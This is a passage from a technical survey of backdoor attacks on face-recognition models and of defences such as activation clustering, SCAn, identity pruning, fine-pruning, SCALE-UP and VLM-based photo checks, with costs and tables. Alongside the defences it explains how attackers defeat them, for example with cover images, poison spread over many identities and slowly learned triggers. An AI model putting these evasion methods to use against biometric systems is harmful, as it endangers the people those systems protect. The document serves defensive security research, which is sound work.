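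The researchers say that pairing should also detect all-to-one backdoors, although they didn't test any. This seems plausible, because such a trigger also moves a face to where a clean model wouldn't put it. Pairing might even raise an alarm when the accomplice enrols. It might also reveal weight surgery when one of the affected people appears. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) describes another check on individual photographs using a vision-language model.

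### Testing a list of wearable objects

A defender who expects an intruder to wear something ordinary can search among real objects instead of arbitrary patterns. Raj and colleagues did this for a DeepID classifier with 1,283 identities. Their method first searches for any pattern that makes the model choose a given identity. It then takes each object from a list, finds the position and size at which the object most resembles that pattern, and pastes it onto clean photographs at that position and size. The objects that fool the model most often are the likely triggers.

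The researchers trained 50 models with one object as the trigger and ten that responded only to two objects together. Their list had 50 objects, made up of sunglasses, hats, bow ties, false moustaches and masks that were similar but not identical to the attacker's. A longer list added 101 unrelated objects. Brute force means pasting every object at many positions and sizes.

| Trigger | Objects on the list | Correct object in top five | Same, brute force | Found an object that works over 80% of the time | Same, brute force |
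|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 50 | 74% | 56% | 92% | 82% |
| One object | 151 | 68% | 38% | 96% | 84% |
| Two objects | 50 | 20% | 0% | 80% | 10% |

The method often finds an object that sets off the backdoor, even if it's not the one the attacker chose. A guard at a door may only need to know that red glasses of some kind are suspicious. However, the researchers added all the objects digitally, and real ones would be less consistent.

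These figures apply only when the defender already knows that the model has a backdoor and which identity it targets. Otherwise, the defender has to repeat the search for every identity, so the number of searches grows with N. In a test on ten clean and ten backdoored models, this procedure detected 94% of the backdoored ones on average but also flagged half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues describe the false alarms as unintended backdoors. With 1,283 identities and 50 objects, some combination of identity and object may well work as a backdoor by chance.

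The method as published therefore doesn't work on an extractor, but the brute-force version could. The defender could paste each object onto photographs of different people and measure how often the photographs' embeddings match. This requires no target and no list of identities. Sunglasses make different people's embeddings more similar in any model, so the defender would have to compare the results with those of another extractor.

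The table compares the methods. None of the tests covers an all-to-one backdoor in a face extractor, although Le Roux and colleagues almost always succeeded in planting one.

| Method | What determines the cost | What the defender needs | Backdoors tested | Tested on faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallery scan | Number of people enrolled | Weights, stored embeddings, clean photographs | None | No |
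| DECREE | One search, whatever N is | Weights, unlabelled pictures | All-to-one | No |
| Weight comparison | Training dozens of clean models | Weights, model design, clean training data | One-to-one | Yes |
| Model pairing | Two networks for every photograph, whatever N is | Embeddings from two models, about 13,000 unlabelled faces | One-to-one | Yes |
| Raj and colleagues | N searches, plus tests of every object | A classifier's weights, clean photographs, a list of objects | All-to-one, with one or two objects | Yes, on a classifier |

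## What protects a system without scanning the model?

Whoever trains the model can guard against a backdoor by filtering the training photographs or altering what the network learns. A customer who receives a finished model can retrain it as a precaution or check every face the camera sees. None of these defences requires a trigger search for each identity. The data filters also work for extractors, because the organisation that trained the extractor still has the list of training identities.

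### Finding the poisoned photographs

Activation clustering examines the training photographs of one identity at a time. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) train the network on the suspect data, run every training image through it, and record the output of the last hidden layer, which in a face model is the embedding. The network identifies genuine photographs as the target because of the face and poisoned ones because of the trigger, so their embeddings should differ.

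The method reduces each vector to a few numbers and uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split each identity's images into two groups. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, it separated poisoned from genuine examples more than 99% of the time.

K-means always produces two groups, even for a clean identity, so the defender has to decide which splits are suspicious. Clean classes tended to split into halves of similar size, so a small group is one warning sign. The silhouette score measures how clearly the two groups are separated, and a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 is another warning sign. The slowest check is to retrain the model without the suspicious group and use the new model to classify the removed images. If it assigns more of them to one other class than to their own label, they were probably poisoned.

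The size rule assumes that poisoned images are the minority, which is often false in experiments on faces. In the main experiment by Wenger and colleagues, poisoned images outnumbered the target's genuine ones by about three to one. A filter that deleted the smaller group would have deleted the genuine images and kept the poisoned ones.

Tran, Li and Madry (2018) use a similar idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They find the direction in which the vectors of one class vary most, remove the images whose vectors lie furthest out along it, and retrain the model. This often removed all the poisoned images, and the retrained models misclassified triggered images about as rarely as clean models did.

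Both methods fail if the network represents poisoned images much as it does clean ones. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, tested spectral signatures on clean-label poisoned images that don't show the trigger. They applied the filter only to the poisoned class, which had 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and had it remove about 135. For most pairs of classes, it removed no poisoned images, although removing 135 at random would have caught more than a dozen on average. According to Guo, Tondi and Barni, a single-pixel trigger can also leave poisoned and clean images too close together to separate.

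One-to-one backdoors cause the same problem. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found that if an attacker only adds the trigger to images of one class and relabels them, the trigger also works on many other classes. With 200 such images of one kind of traffic sign, the trigger worked on 55% of signs of all kinds. To restrict the trigger to one class, the attacker adds cover images, which show other classes with the trigger but keep their correct labels. When cover images made up 1% of the training data, the trigger worked on 98% of the chosen signs and less than 5% of the others. The network's output then depends on both the trigger and the sign, which makes the poisoned images much harder to tell from genuine ones.

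The next table shows how many clean classes each method would wrongly flag if the defender set it to catch 95% of the infected ones. SCAn is Tang and colleagues' own method.

| Method | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, with cover images | Everyday pictures, ordinary backdoor | Everyday pictures, with cover images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
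| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

### Identities with few photographs

A traffic-sign class has hundreds of images, while the average person has 68 in MS1MV2 and 21 in WebFace42M. With so few images, a harmless coincidence can look like poisoning. If 16 of a person's 21 photographs come from film premieres and five from a beach holiday, k-means may well split them that way and produce a suspiciously small group.

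SCAn, short for Statistical Contamination Analyzer, deals with this by learning from everybody at once. It treats each embedding as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + ε

Here μ is the person's identity and ε is the variation caused by pose, lighting or expression. Tang and colleagues assume that ε follows the same distribution for everyone, since people smile and turn their heads in similar ways. For embeddings of 512 numbers, describing this variation takes about 131,000 values. A defender can estimate them from a clean sample of many people, though not from one person's 21 photographs.

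For each identity, SCAn then asks whether one group or two groups would explain the embeddings better. It measures how much closer the photographs lie to their group's centre when there are two groups. If each centre is simply the average of its group, the improvement is

J = D² · n₁·n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of genuine and poisoned photographs, and D is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations of the ordinary variation. Suppose that D is 4 and the attacker has altered about 30% of a person's photographs. With 48 genuine and 20 poisoned photographs, J is 226. With 15 and 6, it is only 69. Splitting a clean identity also produces some improvement by chance, so poison is harder to detect in a small identity even when the estimate of ordinary variation is perfect. SCAn flags the identities whose J is far above the median.

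Tang and colleagues also tested SCAn on MegaFace, a face dataset with many people and few photographs of each. They trained four backdoored models on it, each with a different trigger, and the target's score was far above everyone else's each time. But the attack images made up 2% of the training set and were all under one name. Since other people had only a few photographs each, counting the photographs per name would also have exposed the target. The test therefore doesn't show whether SCAn could find 20 poisoned photographs among 68.

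The clean sample was 10% of the data in the main tests, but 0.3% was also enough, which would be about 17,000 photographs for MS1MV2. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the sample were poisoned. It began to miss infected classes when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target, although a larger clean sample helped.

An attacker who spread the poison over all identities, as Le Roux and colleagues did when they shuffled the labels, would probably defeat SCAn. SCAn looks for identities that differ from the median, and the median identity would be poisoned too.

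False alarms do little harm at this stage. If SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of 85,000 identities, the developer would lose about 128 people from the training set, which should hardly affect accuracy. A filter needs only one pass through the network per photograph, plus some arithmetic for each identity. Retraining the model after removing the suspicious photographs takes more computation.

### Removing what the network learns first

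A developer can avoid the second training run by removing suspicious identities during the first. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that an extractor trained from scratch typically learned to match triggered faces sooner than it learned ordinary people. They suggest that a simple pattern is easier to learn than the fine details of a face.

Early Identity Pruning is a defence that records how often the network correctly identifies each person during training. Every 500 batches, it removes the person with the highest accuracy from the training set and resets the counts. Once ten people have been removed, training continues normally. (The published pseudocode selects the lowest accuracy, but the text makes clear that it should be the highest.)

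In tests on five extractor designs, the attack success rate was zero after batch 3,000, by which time the defence had removed the photographs of at most six people. Without new poisoned images, the network stopped responding to the trigger. The finished models were about as accurate as normally trained ones, even though the defence had removed nine innocent people's photographs.

The poisoned identity may have been easy to find partly because it had so many photographs. If the test used the same 5% poisoning rate as the main poison-label experiments, the first 500 batches contained about 25,600 triggered photographs, compared with about six photographs of an average person. A network would probably learn any face quickly from that many examples. At β = 0.05%, the lowest rate at which the attack still worked, those batches would contain about 256 triggered photographs, still far more than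 six. In a clean-label attack on an average person, they would contain only about two.

A slowly learned trigger would probably escape this defence. The defence makes its last removal at batch 5,000, before the network has seen all of MS1MV2 once, while Le Roux and colleagues trained their clean extractors for 120 passes. Some triggers, such as the random ones Schneider and colleagues tested, take much longer than one pass to learn. Le Roux and colleagues report no test with a trigger designed to be learned slowly. A developer could keep removing people for longer, but by then the network also identifies many ordinary people correctly, so the poisoned identity no longer stands out.

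The defence probably has two other gaps. If the poison is spread over 85,000 names, removing ten of them leaves nearly all of it in place. If a developer starts from a clean pretrained extractor, the network already recognises ordinary faces, so it can't learn a new trigger before it learns those faces.

The settings would also need adjusting for a larger dataset. In WebFace42M, 500 batches of 1,024 photographs contain on average one photograph for every four people in the dataset. Someone who appears once and is identified correctly has an accuracy of 100%, and would be removed before a poisoned identity with thousands of photographs and an accuracy of 99%.

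### Repairing a finished model

A customer who doesn't have the training photographs can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a two-step method. The customer first runs clean images through the network and removes neurons that stay inactive, stopping when accuracy on a trusted test set has dropped by more than an agreed amount. The customer then fine-tunes the remaining network by training it a little further on clean images.

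The first step, pruning, is useful because a backdoor often relies on neurons that ordinary images don't activate, so fine-tuning on clean images hardly changes them. An attacker who expects pruning can move the backdoor into neurons that ordinary images do activate, but fine-tuning changes those.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg tested fine-pruning against three attacks, one of them on face recognition. When the attacker wanted a particular wrong answer, fine-pruning reduced the success rate to zero in most cases, even if the attacker had prepared for pruning. It was less effective against an attack on traffic sign recognition in which any wrong answer counted as success. The success rate of that attack fell from 99% to 29%, or from 90% to 37% if the attacker had prepared for pruning.

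Backdoors triggered by everyday objects could be harder to remove. If sunglasses activate mostly the usual neurons, as Wenger and colleagues suspect, the pruning step has little to remove. One-to-one backdoors can also survive repair. Tang and colleagues tried two other repair methods on models trained with cover images, and the attack success rate fell only from 76% to 74% with one and from 98% to 92% with the other.

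Unlearning is more precise, because it retrains the model to ignore one particular pattern. Wang and colleagues nearly removed the backdoor from their YouTube Faces model this way. But the defender has to scan the model to find that pattern, so unlearning also requires the scan's computation and can't remove backdoors the scan misses.

Fine-pruning doesn't need a list of identities, so it could in principle work on an extractor. The customer could run any clean faces through the extractor to find inactive neurons, prune them, and then fine-tune with labelled photographs of other people. The customer never learns whether the supplier had planted a backdoor.

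### Checking each face in use

The model's operator can also leave the backdoor in place and try to stop faces that carry a trigger. *From Detection to Correction* presents TrueBiometric, a system that shows each photograph to five commercial vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. The five were Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and two OpenAI models, o4-mini-high and GPT-4.1. Each one receives a fixed prompt to look for stickers, unnatural makeup, noise or accessories that seem digitally added. If at least three flag the photograph, the system treats it as poisoned.

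The researchers tested this on 100 photographs from each of two face collections.

| | PubFig | Labeled Faces in the Wild |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned photographs flagged | 10 of 10 | 17 of 17 |
| Clean photographs flagged by the vote | 5 of 90 (5.6%) | 1 of 83 (1.2%) |
| Clean photographs flagged by Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 47.8% | 7.2% |
| Clean photographs flagged by GPT-4.1 alone | 0% | 0% |

The vote caught all 27 poisoned faces, but a method that misses one in ten would still catch all 27 about 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 alone classified all 200 photographs correctly, so adding four more models made the result slightly worse. An operator couldn't have known beforehand which model would do best, and newer models may rank differently.

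The models are prompted to look mainly for signs of digital editing, which a real pair of sunglasses doesn't leave. The models would have to either ignore the sunglasses or flag everyone who wears them. Makeup poses a similar problem because many people wear it to work.

TrueBiometric also tries to correct flagged photographs. It changes the pixels step by step until a classifier trained only on clean data gives the right name, and this succeeded every time. However, the procedure requires the right name in advance, which is what a face recognition system is supposed to find out. It also requires a clean classifier, and an operator who had one could use it in place of the suspect model. The largest change to any pixel averaged 22% of the brightness range on PubFig and 33% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. Changes that large can make a classifier give almost any answer, so the perfect success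 rate is unsurprising.

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test that needs much less computation. It makes five copies of a picture, multiplies their pixel values by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 respectively, and caps the results at the maximum brightness. It then checks whether the model gives each copy the same label as the original. An ordinary picture soon becomes unrecognisable and its label changes, but a picture with a trigger tends to keep its label. The score is the fraction of copies that keep the original label, so four out of five gives 0.8. The test marks a picture as suspicious if its score is above a chosen threshold.

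SCALE-UP averaged 0.93 over six attacks on everyday pictures in ten classes and 0.91 on Tiny-ImageNet, on an accuracy scale where guessing gives 0.5. It made the model only about 5% slower because the graphics card processed the copies together. The basic version needs no clean images. A version that uses 100 clean images of each class was slightly more accurate, but for 85,000 identities it would need 8.5 million photographs, more than MS1MV2 contains.

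An attacker who knows about the test can train the model to give correct answers for brightened pictures that contain the trigger. This reduced SCALE-UP's score to 0.47, no better than guessing. But a little random noise disrupted the resulting backdoor.

The experiments didn't include faces, and the test may not work for some face triggers. Brightening an image by multiplying its pixel values leaves black sunglasses black but turns a beige sticky note white, and the network that Le Roux and colleagues trained on such a note seemed to rely on its colour. The test could also miss a one-to-one trigger, because the backdoor needs the wearer's own features and brightening destroys them. An extractor gives no label, so the operator would have to use the best match among enrolled people.

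### Paying once or paying for every face

Scanning a model takes the same amount of work however many people use the system, while checking each face takes more work as traffic grows. TrueBiometric needs five model calls per photograph, and each flagged photograph also needs two rounds of 200 correction steps. At 1,000 faces a day, the five calls per photograph add up to about 1.8 million calls a year. An operator would also be sending every visitor's face to four companies. *From Detection to Correction* gives no price or response time, but warns that outside services bring delays, usage limits and privacy problems.

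As a rough comparison, if each call cost a tenth of a cent, checking a face would cost half a cent. A universal scan of a classifier with 85,000 identities would cost about $5,200 at the earlier estimate of a dollar per hour of computing. That would cover checks on about a million faces, which would take nearly three years at an office with 1,000 checks a day and ten days at an airport with 100,000. If K-Arm were as fast on faces as on ImageNet, the scan would cost only about $5, and the office would spend that much on checks in a day. But the scan, unlike the checks, has to be repeated whenever the model changes.

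TrueBiometric would also stop about 56 innocent people a day in that office at the false alarm rate measured on PubFig, or about 12 at the rate measured on Labeled Faces in the Wild.

To defend against the two-step attack, the operator can check only at enrolment, which avoids most of this work. Checking fifty new employees takes 250 model calls, and a false alarm only requires another photograph. A person could also do this check without a model.

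### What a buyer or operator can do

Researchers planted the backdoors in all these studies, so the high success rates don't show how likely real systems are to be attacked. A buyer has good reason to start with cheap precautions that also help against other kinds of fraud.

Test results are a poor way to tell whether a model has a backdoor. Le Roux and colleagues measured their extractors' error rates following the guidelines that NIST, the US standards institute, uses in its face recognition tests. The backdoored extractors had practically the same balance of false matches and missed matches as the clean ones.

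The buyer should ask where the data and weights came from. Hashes of the photographs can reveal whether any were swapped after their web domains expired, and a hash of the weights shows that the downloaded file is the one the publisher released. These checks don't help if the photographs were already poisoned when they were hashed or if the publisher is dishonest. Access to the training photographs is more useful because the buyer can filter them and limit the number of images per person.

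Supervised enrolment is probably the most effective single measure against the two-step attack. A member of staff takes the photograph with the organisation's own camera, and the new user removes glasses, hats and anything else near the face. This stops sticky notes and printed masks, and prevents anyone from uploading a photograph with a faint wave added. It works even when the trigger exploits a clean model, as the FIBA mask does. It doesn't help against attacks that need no accomplice, such as weight surgery or a printed photograph that gets past a backdoored liveness check.

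Buying the liveness check from a separate supplier makes the worst attacks harder but gives attackers more suppliers to target. Le Roux and colleagues point out that an attacker who wants matching backdoors in two networks has to compromise both suppliers. But one backdoor can be enough, and adding suppliers makes it more likely that the system contains one. If each supplier independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, a system with networks from three suppliers has about a 3% chance of containing at least one backdoor.

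Le Roux and colleagues recommend protecting the liveness check with existing defences for classifiers. The check has only two classes, live and fake, so a scan takes two searches, and each class has thousands of training images for a method such as activation clustering. Neural Cleanse's usual rule fails here because the scan produces only two masks, whose sizes are equally far from the median. The anomaly index is therefore always 0.67, below the threshold of 2. The defender would have to compare the mask sizes with those from liveness checks known to be clean.

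Unnervik and colleagues tested model pairing, in which a second extractor from another source can expose a backdoor in the first. Pairing also protects against some attacks that get past supervised enrolment, as the last column of the table shows.

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of photographs and weights | Pictures swapped on expired domains, altered copies of a model | Earlier poisoning, a dishonest publisher |
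| Filtering the training photographs | Many poisoned photographs under one name | Poison spread over many names, a dishonest trainer |
| Supervised enrolment without accessories | Two-step attacks with worn or held triggers, including printed masks | Weight surgery, one-to-one backdoors, a backdoored liveness check |
| Liveness check from a separate supplier | One supplier planting matching backdoors in both networks | A backdoor in the liveness check itself, triggers that look live |
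| Second extractor | Weight surgery, one-to-one backdoors in one extractor | Backdoors shared through a common dataset, a backdoored liveness check |
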